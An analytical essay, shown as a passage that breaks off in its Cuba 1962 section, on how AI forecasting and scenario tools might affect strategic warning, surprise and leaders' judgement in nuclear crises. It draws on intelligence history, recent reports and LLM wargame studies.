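# AI forecasting, strategic surprise and judgement in nuclear crises

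## Surprise, warning and decisions in a nuclear crisis

Strategic warning is intelligence, given to leaders days to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing a major hostile act. The United States has employed specialists to produce it since the late 1940s. Governments are beginning to use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work. Some of this software estimates how likely an adversary is to act, and some writes scenarios of what the adversary might do and how a crisis might unfold. In a crisis between states with nuclear weapons, these estimates and scenarios reach very few people, who may have to act on them before anyone can check them.

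Suppose the leader of a nuclear-armed state hears from her intelligence chief that a rival is probably preparing a nuclear strike. Mobile missile launchers have left their garrisons, and the rival's commanders have stopped using their usual radio channels. Her generals want to raise the alert by dispersing the bombers, sending more submarines to sea and moving part of the government into shelters. She has until the evening to answer. If she agrees, and the rival is only holding an exercise, her preparations may convince it that she means to attack. If she refuses, and the chief is right, the strike may destroy much of her force and kill her before she can order a reply.

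### What the leader needs to know

A warning analyst has to start with what the rival's forces can do today. Grabo (1987), who had spent thirty years in that job for the US Department of Defense, sets out the questions to ask in *Warning Intelligence*. They include whether the adversary is mobilising, whether units have left their home bases, what state the supplies, aircraft, ships and missiles are in, and whether the government has imposed unusual secrecy. Analysts can answer many of these questions with satellites and intercepted messages, but people have often grossly misjudged what an enemy's army could do.

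An attacker's capability also depends on how ready the defender is. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) describes how Israeli intelligence reportedly had Hamas's plan for the attack of 7 October 2023 at least a year in advance. Officers dismissed the plan because they assumed Hamas would have to fight through an alert Israeli army, which it could not have done. On the day of the attack, the units on the border were at half strength for the holiday and nobody had alerted them.

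The rival's intentions are harder to establish than its capabilities. Grabo points out that nobody can count political decisions the way they count tanks. A government has to take very few political steps before it attacks, and those it chooses to take, such as threats or fierce propaganda, often signal something other than an attack. Lying about politics is also easier than hiding an army. The same government may behave differently from one crisis to the next. The Soviet Union gave at most ambiguous hints in 1962 that it was putting missiles into Cuba, but in 1968 it pressed Czechoslovakia quite openly before invading. Finally, the rival's leaders may not yet have decided what to do.

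Analysts tend to fill the gap with assumptions about what a sensible government would do. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the United States picked up many signals in 1950 that China was about to enter the Korean War, but General Douglas MacArthur and his staff thought such a step irrational and took no action. Michael Handel, the scholar of surprise on whose work Wirtz builds, described the resulting paradox that the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, which makes the attack less risky.

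Even if a leader reads her rival's intention correctly, she must still guess how it will react to her own choice. Grabo writes that an alert may deter an attack, or it may set off a pre-emptive strike that would not otherwise have come. The leader therefore wants two forecasts, the probability of a strike if she raises the alert and the probability if she does not. These are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some other event or action occurs first. Past crises are poor evidence of the difference between the two. Leaders raise alerts when they already think war is near, so the fact that alerts often come before fighting does not show whether they helped to cause it.

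### Surprise and warning

A strategic surprise is an event of great consequence that the victim's leaders did not expect, or did not expect in that form or at that time. Whether an event counts as a surprise depends on the leaders' expectations, regardless of what their analysts knew. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) explains that a decision-maker can receive a warning and still not expect the event, because the warning may have come too early, concerned something that looked improbable, or competed with a more pressing threat.

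Some victims of a surprise attack do not expect one at all, but more often they expect it at another time. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, American analysts in Vietnam detected the Communist build-up but did not foresee a major attack during the Tet holiday. Other victims expect an attack in the wrong place or fail to imagine the method, as with the airliners of 11 September 2001. Weapons can also appear early or in an unexpected place. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. In 1962 American officials knew that Soviet missiles existed but were shocked that the Soviet Union would risk sending them to Cuba. These differences matter for any forecasting system. A forecast of a 90% chance of war with Japan in December 1941 could have been right without leading the United States to move its fleet from Hawaii.

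Tactical warning is warning that an attack is under way, or so close that nobody can call the forces back. Strategic warning comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, and ideally to prevent the attack. The leader in the example has strategic warning. She would have tactical warning if her radars detected missiles in flight. Grabo observes that commanders who have had no strategic warning may ignore or misread the tactical warning when it arrives. Grabo also holds that a warning is useless until the decision-maker has heard it, knows that it is a warning, and has enough trust in the people who gave it to act.

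### Signals, noise and false alarms

Good intelligence does not guarantee good warning. The best-known demonstration is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a history of the months before Japan attacked the American fleet on 7 December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments, but it still missed the attack. Wohlstetter distinguished between signals, the evidence that points to the coming event, and noise, the mass of evidence that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. In 1941 much evidence pointed to a Japanese advance southwards or into Siberia. The evidence that pointed to Hawaii was scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy kept some from people who needed it.

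The signals look clear today because everyone knows which ones mattered. At the time, Wohlstetter wrote, there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). Collecting more evidence does not solve this problem, because it brings in more noise along with more signals. People notice the reports that fit what they already expect. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called the danger "a poverty of expectations", a habit of watching for a few familiar threats.

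Grabo draws a more hopeful lesson from the same case. Commanders could have prevented the disaster by making full use of the available reconnaissance forces to search for the Japanese task force. Judging an attack on Pearl Harbor even ten per cent likely would probably have led someone to disperse the fleet.

An agency that warns of an attack when it puts the chance at ten per cent will usually be wrong. Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation of intelligence can eliminate both false alarms and missed attacks. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and leaders who have heard many false alarms pay less attention, which cancels the gain in sensitivity. In 1973, for example, the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than it did in October. No attack came in May, and by the time Egypt and Syria attacked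 in October, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost the standing to challenge the intelligence officers and could not persuade his colleagues, even though he was right.

A warning can be accurate when it is given and still look like a false alarm later. In the early months of the Second World War, an informant in Berlin passed on accurate warnings of Hitler's offensive in Western Europe, but they came to look foolish because Hitler repeatedly postponed it. Grabo recalls that neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces when the attack came on 10 May 1940. A warning can also prevent the attack it predicts. If the attacker learns that he has lost surprise and cancels, the people who predicted the attack seem to have been wrong. Someone who never warns, meanwhile, can build up a very good record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from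 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was wrong only twice.

When to warn depends on how likely an attack is and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would do. Analysts face this choice before leaders do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats Pearl Harbor as a problem in decision analysis, in which an analyst who has seen some signals must either alert the decision-maker now or wait to learn more. The wording of a warning can also be unclear. The intelligence chief in the example said "probably", but one scheme that Grabo cites equated "probable" with anything from 60 to 90 per cent, and studies found that such words meant different things even to people who had spent a long time discussing the same evidence. A number would make clear what the chief meant, though many analysts resist giving one when the evidence is thin and changing by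 the hour.

### What nuclear weapons change

Dispersing the fleet at Pearl Harbor would have done the United States little harm if Japan had not attacked. A nuclear alert is riskier, because the bombers, submarines and launchers it protects from a first strike could also carry one out, and from outside the two kinds of preparation look much alike. The rival may also be moving its launchers in response to something the leader's own forces did recently. Grabo warns that analysts who do not know what their own side is doing can mistake a defensive move for an offensive one. Grabo's rule for crises in general is that a massive and sudden build-up beyond any defensive need probably means that a state intends to use force or expects to have to. This rule is less helpful in a nuclear crisis, because a frightened nuclear power has good defensive reasons to move everything it has.

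Much of the fear in a nuclear crisis comes from the prospect of striking second. A state with a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate, can wait out an ambiguous warning, but one that expects to lose its weapons, or the leaders with authority to use them, has a reason to launch early. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes how AI could increase this fear without forecasting anything. If AI let one side reliably track mobile launchers and submerged submarines, the other side would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and might become more willing to strike first.

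The time leaders have to decide varies more than popular accounts suggest. Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, writes that a leader may have only minutes if the state plans to launch its missiles on tactical warning, before the incoming warheads land. In other situations, leaders may have days or weeks. Decisions made over days or weeks and decisions made in minutes also affect each other. A leader who has read on Monday that an attack is likely will interpret an odd radar return on Thursday differently from one who has not.

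No two nuclear-armed states have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, and when the United States used two nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, no other state had any. Analysts therefore have to reason from crises that ended without a nuclear strike, from conventional surprise attacks and from wargames. Grabo thought that in a nuclear crisis the fear of provoking war could outweigh the fear of surprise attack. Analysts cannot tell from experience whether leaders would be right to put the fear of provoking war first.

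### Forecast and foresight

A forecast is a probability for a defined event within a defined time, such as a 5 per cent chance that the rival will detonate a nuclear weapon outside its own territory in the next thirty days. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether such a forecast was accurate, but a long run of forecasts can be checked, because events given a 5 per cent chance should happen about one time in twenty.

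Foresight means exploring several possible futures to prepare for them, without predicting which will happen. A planning staff might write four accounts of the coming month, including one in which an accident at a missile base starts the trouble, and ask what the leader would wish she had arranged beforehand. The exercise can be useful even if none of the four comes true. Brenner (2026) recounts in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that senior American officers refused in 1941 to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the attack too improbable, judging a foresight exercise as if it were a forecast.

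The opposite mistake is to treat a scenario as a forecast. Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because more things have to happen as described, even though the detail can make it seem more likely.

### Three kinds of AI tool

The oldest kind of AI forecasting is the statistical model of conflict risk. Its builders start with event data, which are records of who did what to whom, where and on what date; people or programs extract them from news reports. The builders add slower-moving facts such as income, form of government and past wars, and arrange everything by month for each country or pair of countries. They then fit the model to the past, so that it gives high scores to the months that came before fighting and low scores to the rest. In a simple version, logistic regression, the program multiplies each indicator x by a weight b, adds up the results and converts the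 sum into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

More elaborate versions combine hundreds of decision trees. The builders test the model on later months that they left out of the fitting and, if it does well, feed in the latest data to get a risk score. The score is an estimate of how often past situations with similar indicators led to fighting. Such a model needs many past examples of the thing it predicts. It can score the risk of a border clash, but no nuclear power has ever launched a nuclear strike on another, so for that the builders can only predict some more common event that might come first.

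A language-model forecaster is a program built around one or more language models, which are AI systems that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, write scenarios and estimate probabilities. A user poses a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as whether a rival state will announce a nuclear test by 31 March. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. The program then fetches news articles and reports, drops the irrelevant ones and shortens the rest. The model writes out the considerations on each side and estimates a probability, often by starting with the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen, and adjusting for the news. The program repeats this process several times, sometimes with different models, and takes the median or another average of the results. It may then correct for a known bias, such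 as staying too close to fifty per cent.

The result is an estimate of how likely a particular event is by a particular date, given what the system could read. Because the model can argue from analogy, it can, unlike a statistical model, take on questions for which no dataset exists. Agreement among its runs is only weak evidence that the estimate is right, because ten estimates from one model that has read the same ten articles are little more informative than one. Grabo called the same problem among human sources false confirmation, in which several apparently independent reports share a single origin.

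Generative systems produce moves and stories. The user gives a language model a description of the crisis and a role, such as the rival's government, with details of its forces, its doctrine and its leader's speeches. The model then writes what that government would do next. In a fuller simulation, several copies of the model play different governments. Each copy picks from a list of actions or writes its own, and an umpire (a person, a program or another model) decides the consequences and describes the new situation to every player. This repeats for a set number of turns, and the user can run the whole game hundreds of times.

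The runs are a foresight exercise that shows what the rival might do and how events might then unfold. If 30 runs in 100 end in nuclear use, that 30 per cent describes how one model behaves under one set of instructions, and it should not be treated as a forecast. Learning how it relates to the real chance of nuclear use would require comparing such counts with the outcomes of real crises. No such comparison is possible for nuclear use between nuclear powers, because it has never happened.

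A decision-support system is software that analyses information and gives a decision-maker estimates or options. It can show a risk score, a percentage and a story side by side, and armed forces already use such systems for conventional operations. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But he expected AI to influence nuclear decisions through the intelligence assessments and conventional systems that feed them, and thought leaders might not know it had shaped what they read. The chief's "probably" could be based on any of the three tools or on none, and the leader would have to ask to find out.

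### Four views and five questions

Writers on AI forecasting disagree about how it will affect a leader's judgement. Some think AI can spot preparations earlier, help to tell an exercise from an attack and lay out responses short of force, giving the leader more time and options. Brenner argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026) that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not end strategic surprise, because the data have gaps, adversaries deceive, and people misread or politicise what they receive. Others worry most that vivid, persuasive AI-generated scenarios will make unlikely wars seem normal, make ambiguous moves look hostile and lead each side to act on its own predictions. A fourth group gives more weight to weapons and politics than to forecasts. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026)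 that the more confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the less reason they have to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear affairs.

They disagree on five questions. How accurate are AI forecasts, and how useful is that accuracy for attacks that almost never happen? Do decision-makers defer to a machine's estimate? Do AI-generated scenarios exaggerate escalation (an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use)? Can a forecast help cause the crisis it predicts? And can an organisation use a forecast without letting it determine the decision?

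## The case that AI gives leaders more time and more options

There are two main arguments that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis. The first is that AI could help them find out sooner, and on better evidence, whether an attack is coming, so they have less reason to rush. The second is that AI could generate scenarios they would have missed, including what the adversary may fear and how a war could stop. The first argument depends on accurate forecasts, but scenarios can be useful without them.

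### Why earlier warning could slow a crisis down

The leader in the earlier example had until the evening to decide whether to disperse her bombers. Suppose that three weeks before, software that compares satellite images with years of records had detected unusual fuel deliveries to the rival's missile bases. She could have used those weeks to send an envoy, ask allies what they had seen, check that her communications would survive an attack and arrange for a deputy to stay outside the capital. None of these steps would look much like preparation for a first strike. By that evening she would have less to fear from waiting, because an attack would be less likely to leave nobody able to order retaliation.

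Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes a similar case for using AI in the sensor networks that detect incoming missiles. An AI model can find patterns faster than a person and analyse more data, and if this gives leaders longer to decide, it could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. The gain would be minutes once missiles are in the air, but it could be days or weeks in strategic warning.

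A better-founded estimate can also show that nothing is wrong. The missile brigade may leave its garrison every October, and the closed road may be under repair. An analyst who knows this can explain the activity before anyone proposes an alert. Messmer recounts how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, reached such a judgement without help in September 1983, when an early warning system signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five, and he knew that the system was new and little tested, so he treated the alert as a false alarm. He was right, as the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Messmer tells the story as a caution about machines, but supporters of AI would like software to help people reason as Petrov did, by comparing the evidence with what a real attack would look like.

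Betts's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms applies when an agency lowers its warning threshold without improving its evidence. An agency can reduce both kinds of error if it gets evidence that better distinguishes exercises from attack preparations.

### A plan for AI in strategic warning

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at Britain's Alan Turing Institute have set out what it might take for AI to give leaders more time and more options. For their report, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed three years of research and interviewed officials, academics and companies between September and December 2024. They found no AI system that could consistently and accurately predict where a crisis would break out or what would follow.

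They hope AI can help in two more modest ways. It could track more signs of rising risk than human analysts can, and it could quickly work out what might happen after a shock, which would be most valuable in countries that intelligence agencies usually neglect. They compare this to watching for a forest fire, where analysts could map the tinder and predict the fire's path without knowing when someone will strike the match.

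The models available at the time covered very different periods. Some scored each country's risk up to two years ahead, though most policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark. Others estimated the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, weeks or months in advance. Models that predicted where something would happen usually covered no more than the next week and small areas such as the Taiwan Strait. None of these models offered a prediction of a particular attack several weeks ahead, which the leader in the example would want.

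Balakrishnan and colleagues name two main obstacles, the first being that data on conflict are scarce and inconsistent. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but a rare political event may have little in common with frequent ones. Most collections of conflict data contain hundreds of examples at best, and the researchers would like tens of thousands, each with its background conditions, trigger and aftermath recorded. The relevant signs also vary by place. Bread subsidies matter more to stability in Egypt, and oil matters more in Nigeria. For nuclear crises, the worst gap may be in data on what calms a crisis down, which hardly anyone has systematically collected.

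The second obstacle is that individuals are hard to model. A leader may act on impulse, seize an opportunity or set out to deceive, and even good secret intelligence may not reveal what she intends. People no agency would think of watching can also start a crisis, like the fruit seller who triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire. An AI model might therefore show that a country is volatile without being able to predict when a crisis will start.

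AI models have improved a great deal since those interviews. This eases the shortage of data, since a language model can use scattered reports that nobody has turned into a dataset. It helps much less with predicting what a leader will do when she has not yet made up her mind.

The plan has three phases. In the first, the American and British agencies would agree on common standards and collect the missing data, including dating-app records that reveal where troops are. In the second, they would run a set of separate models, some built by companies on public data and others by governments on secret data. Analysts would compare the results with one another and with ordinary intelligence. At this stage, the models would need only to be thought-provoking, not accurate. In the third phase, the agencies would build a single simulation and run it tens of thousands of times to study how conflicts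 might begin.

The agencies could test a model by giving it only what analysts knew before Pearl Harbor or 11 September 2001 and checking whether it predicted the attack. This is a reasonable test of a statistical model, but a language model trained on histories of these attacks could draw the answer from them, so its success would be weak evidence that it can forecast.

The researchers' rough estimates of staffing and set-up costs draw on a 2019 study of new American military space organisations. The data phase would need 40 to 300 people and $10 million to $60 million a year. The family of models would need about 1,200 people and cost $220 million to $560 million to set up, then $240 million to $460 million a year. The final simulation might need only 400 to 600 people, but setting it up could cost more than $1 billion, and training its large models would add computing costs that could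 reach billions more. The researchers weigh these sums against the consequences of failing to foresee a crisis, which they do not quantify.

Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that the two governments start a large programme covering every part of the warning process, share the work with allies, pair the software with human analysts under strict safeguards, and encourage policymakers to use the extra time. This last step may be the hardest. They concede that a leader who hears of a danger earlier may decide that it can wait. The leader may also refuse to believe the warning, as European intelligence services and the Ukrainian government did before Russia's invasion in 2022, according to *THE PHONE CALL* (Taipei Times, 2026).

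### What governments already use

The best-known success belongs to Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that the company used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty, for an American government client. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, says the software draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages, including news and satellite images. Rhombus also says it alerts governments it declines to name to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations.

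A forecast made four months before the invasion would date from October 2021. The Intercept (2022), citing current and former officials, reported that the CIA was still saying in January 2022 that Vladimir Putin had not decided to invade, and that he made the final decision just before the attack. The forecast could still have been sound, because Russia had been massing troops for months and a forecaster can judge a decision likely before anyone has made it. But one success is weak evidence of skill. Bajak does not report how Rhombus worded the question or how many other events it predicted with the same confidence. If the company also gave an 80 per cent chance to five invasions that never happened, its Ukraine forecast would be less impressive.

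Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the Ukraine prediction only as reportedly accurate. They also cite Raven Sentry, a US military system that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. The Taliban attacked often, so the system's developers had many cases to learn from, an advantage nobody will have in predicting nuclear strikes.

The use closest to the favourable view was in a recent crisis between India and Pakistan. Analysts reportedly used software to clarify what was happening at Pakistani military bases, which reduced the risk that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. It is unclear whether anyone would have made that mistake without the software.

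India and Pakistan exchanged strikes for four days in May 2025, in their most significant crisis for several decades, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025). India says it used several AI tools, including one trained on 26 years of data on Pakistan's military. An article in The Jerusalem Post treats the use of AI in command systems as a source of strategic superiority. A tool that tracks an adversary's units closely enough to explain their movements may also help to target them, so it may reassure the side that owns it while making the other side more afraid.

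The CIA has experimented with a chatbot that simulates conversations with individual leaders, in order to understand them better. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using another CIA system, Osiris, which writes annotated summaries of public information and answers questions about them. The officials Bajak interviewed were interested in generative AI but wary of it. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, compared it to a "crazy, drunk friend" who has real insights but also makes things up. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the agency, expected it to be very useful for wargames but doubted that any president would accept a judgement supported only by a black box.

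The Chinese military reportedly has a system called StarSee that helps commanders decide by combining intelligence with information about the current situation. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, stressed to the Senate Armed Services Committee that better data integration and decision support were important in modernising nuclear command and control. In August 2026 NATO announced that its Maven Smart System had reached full operational capability, after headquarters had used it in exercises to follow events and support decisions, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). These examples show that AI is entering military headquarters, but they provide no evidence that it can predict what an adversary will decide.

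### Seeing the crisis from the other side

A leader who fears an attack may struggle to notice that her rival is afraid too. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises an argument by the international relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler that AI could help, using the Cuban missile crisis as an example. They argue that software can analyse the evidence without fear or other emotion and help leaders work out the several motives a rival might have for the same act. They think this could help leaders take the rival's perspective and find more ways to show restraint, though critics expect such systems to make extreme escalation look more plausible and so leave leaders with fewer options.

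Empathy, in this argument, means understanding what the other side thinks and fears, which a leader can do without sharing those feelings or approving of the rival. Wheeler and Ken Booth had earlier written about a form of empathy that matters especially in a crisis. It is the ability to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused that fear.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how valuable this kind of understanding can be. On 27 October 1962 President Kennedy doubted he could negotiate the Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, disagreed. He thought Khrushchev might settle if he could say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy pledged not to invade and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw his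 missiles.

Few governments have an adviser like Thompson for every adversary. A model trained on everything a rival leader had said and written in public could offer this kind of advice at any hour, including to a leader whose own experts disagreed or were afraid to contradict her. But Thompson had spent time with Khrushchev in person, whereas the model would have only the public record, which consists largely of what a government wants others to believe. A model can list fear among a rival's possible motives, but a person still has to judge how frightened the rival is. Holmes and Wheeler accept that software cannot experience fear or trust, and want it to complement human judgement under human oversight.

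### Mapping how a war might go, and how it might stop

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Leo Keay argues that the value of AI lies in mapping many plausible routes through a conflict, with the drawbacks and risks of each. He thinks policymakers are wrong to judge AI by whether it can predict the outcome of a war or which side will turn to nuclear weapons. There have been only a few nuclear crises to learn from, and AI analysts could examine millions of scenarios where a human staff can examine only a handful.

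Keay had language models play out a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger one in 2035 that also involved Russia. In earlier simulations at King's College London, models had readily used nuclear weapons against each other, but Keay found those scenarios too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. Keay therefore gave the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required them to weigh escalation against restraint before each decision. Keay ran the simulation hundreds of times under different conditions and compared the outcomes.

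In these runs, a side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, before its survival as a state was in doubt. The strikes tended to be limited, with military aims. Clear victories were rare, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises and political-military analysis reached the same conclusion about when nuclear use becomes likely. The model had already received lessons from wargames, so this agreement supports the conclusion less than it seems to.

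A leader can still use the results without treating them as a forecast. If many of the simulated wars pause after a first nuclear strike, she can ask her staff now what she would offer during such a pause, who would carry the message and whether the rival's leader could still receive it. If they can't answer the last question, she may decide not to target the rival's communications. Keay imagines a group of specialised models working on such problems, including one that looks only for ways to end the war.

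In *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used AI to explore how the fighting in Ukraine might end. Their analysis suggested that a lasting agreement would need outside mediation, security guarantees and a means of enforcement. Historical research had already reached similar conclusions, so the study is better evidence that AI can list sensible options than that it can think of new ones.

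Mapping possibilities can easily turn back into predicting outcomes. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* proposes that a commander ask an AI model which of several strike options is most likely to end a conflict and which is most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear reply, then treat the answer as one input among others. Such a ranking consists of conditional forecasts about events that have never happened. It might prompt a useful discussion of how the enemy would react, but nobody could check whether the ranking was correct.

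Mistakes of this kind matter less in training, where an officer can still learn from an implausible AI opponent and nobody will raise an alert because of it. In *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, Garinet and Murphy (2026) propose that young officers practise, with trained instructors and continuing evaluation, against AI-generated adversaries that adapt as real ones do.

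### A missile brigade leaves its base

This invented example shows what a useful system would have to do. A rival's missile brigade leaves its base overnight. The system offers three explanations, each with a probability and a note of what should happen next if it is true. Later that day, satellites show that warheads have left storage. The system then updates its estimates using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the new evidence under that explanation, then divides each result by the sum of the three results.

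| Explanation | Starting probability | What should happen next | Chance that warheads would leave storage | Probability after they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 70% | The launchers return on schedule, and leaders keep their public engagements | 2% | 8% |
| Fear of being attacked | 27% | The launchers scatter and hide, and the rival relaxes if the other side stands down | 50% | 77% |
| Preparation for a strike | 3% | Other forces get ready at the same time, whatever the other side does | 90% | 15% |

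For a strike, the calculation is:

(0.03 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.90) ≈ 0.15

The leader has good reason to worry, since the chance of an attack has risen fivefold. But the most likely explanation is now that the rival is frightened. If the system had considered only an exercise and an attack, with the same ratio between their starting probabilities, the same evidence would have raised the chance of an attack to 66 per cent. Leaving out the rival's fear would have produced that alarming figure even though the data and arithmetic were correct.

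The system must also suggest a response that makes sense under all three explanations. She could keep the bombers at their bases with crews ready to leave, postpone a naval exercise near the rival's coast, ask about the brigade over the hotline and point more satellites at the warhead stores, then review the decision in six hours. These steps give a frightened rival some reason to calm down, and its reaction provides new evidence, though a rival preparing to attack might pretend to relax. She can still disperse the bombers later, but if the attack comes within those six hours, she may lose aircraft that an immediate dispersal would have saved. A leader who could retaliate with submarines alone can accept that risk more easily than one who relies on bombers.

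### What has to be true for this to work

The argument about warning depends on accurate estimates, and good scores on ordinary political questions would not guarantee accuracy in a nuclear crisis. Messmer points out that data from nuclear crises are scarce, so a system trained on other kinds of crisis may miss or misread the signals. Errors in either direction can be dangerous. If software mistakes preparations for an attack for an exercise, the leader loses her reason to protect her forces just when they are at risk.

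An adversary or a propagandist can also corrupt the evidence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has warned that AI-generated disinformation could have helped turn the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 into a longer confrontation with a risk of nuclear war, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash*. Software that scans social media for early signs of trouble would take in much of the same disinformation, so its extra sources would help only if it could filter out the unreliable ones.

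Leaders and analysts must also be willing and able to question the estimate. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists meaningful human control of nuclear decisions as one of five principles for using AI. Formal control is not enough if people have no time to exercise it. Messmer cites reports that the people using Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. Temperament may matter too, so a system that helps one president slow down may not help the next to do so. Johnson's *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will handle the same machine advice very differently from leaders attached to a fixed doctrine.

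An early forecast also gives leaders no extra time if it sets off an immediate response. *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP* (White, 2026) describes a shift from the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to software that predicts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a threshold. White wants commanders to set strict thresholds, test the algorithms under stress and install automatic circuit-breakers before any fighting starts. In strategic warning a person would still give the order, but a rule requiring a higher alert when the estimate reaches 70 per cent would use up the time that the early warning had provided.

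Finally, the scenarios have to include restraint. If few people have recorded how crises calmed down, a model has little material for learning how leaders back down successfully. Keay had to build the choice between escalation and restraint into the simulation. The designers of a crisis system would likewise have to include both in its list of options, so that a leader who asks what she can do about the missile brigade sees that she could make a telephone call or postpone the exercise, as well as the options involving the bombers.

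## The case that no forecasting system will end surprise

Leaders with better warning than any of their predecessors could still be surprised. Joel Brenner, who headed American counterintelligence policy under the first three directors of national intelligence, thinks this will remain true however capable AI becomes. He draws on two intelligence failures, over Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1973.

### Brenner's argument

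Forecasters often lack the data they need. American agencies struggle to collect intelligence on closed states such as North Korea, and laws and classification rules limit which data they can use. Some data is also false, and AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes are adding to the problem. Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, which algorithms generate to match the statistical properties of real data, but it only reproduces patterns in past data. Governments could loosen their own classification rules, but they cannot force a rival to disclose its war plans.

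A model trained on past events is also likely to go wrong when a government does something for the first time. And governments react to what others do. Carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain, as Brenner points out, but a rival that sees its enemy preparing may change its plans, and the forecast may then no longer hold.

Brenner also argues that the future is contingent, in that the same present can lead to several futures. Sherman Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, drew a related distinction from his years as chairman of the CIA's Board of National Estimates. Better spying could improve the American count of Soviet heavy bombers, because some Soviet official knew the exact number, but nobody knew what the Soviet leaders would do about a question they had not yet settled. Some upheavals do not even depend on one government's decision. There was no plan for a spy to steal before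 the fall of the Shah of Iran or the collapse of the Soviet Union, both of which INSS (2025), an Israeli security institute, classes as "diffuse surprises".

Because events are contingent, no forecast can be certain, but Brenner makes the stronger claim that probabilities cannot capture the future at all. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that AI will improve short-term political forecasts, because a long series of such forecasts can be informative even when each event could have gone either way.

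Finally, an excellent forecast is useless to a leader who refuses to believe it. Brenner's most recent example is President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Brenner does not expect a machine with humanlike general intelligence to solve this problem, because it would have its own point of view, defend it persuasively and could itself be surprised.

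Brenner still wants governments to adopt AI as quickly as they can. He expects it to help them plan, decide how best to spread limited forces against possible attacks, and gain extra hours or days of warning. That extra time would help the leader who has until the evening to decide about her bombers.

### Cuba, 1962

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose rapidly in the summer of 1962, and American intelligence had to judge whether nuclear missiles would follow. In the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), dated 19 September, the agencies concluded that the buildup was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government. They saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they thought deploying them there would be incompatible with Soviet practice, because it would mean taking far greater risks than Moscow had taken before.

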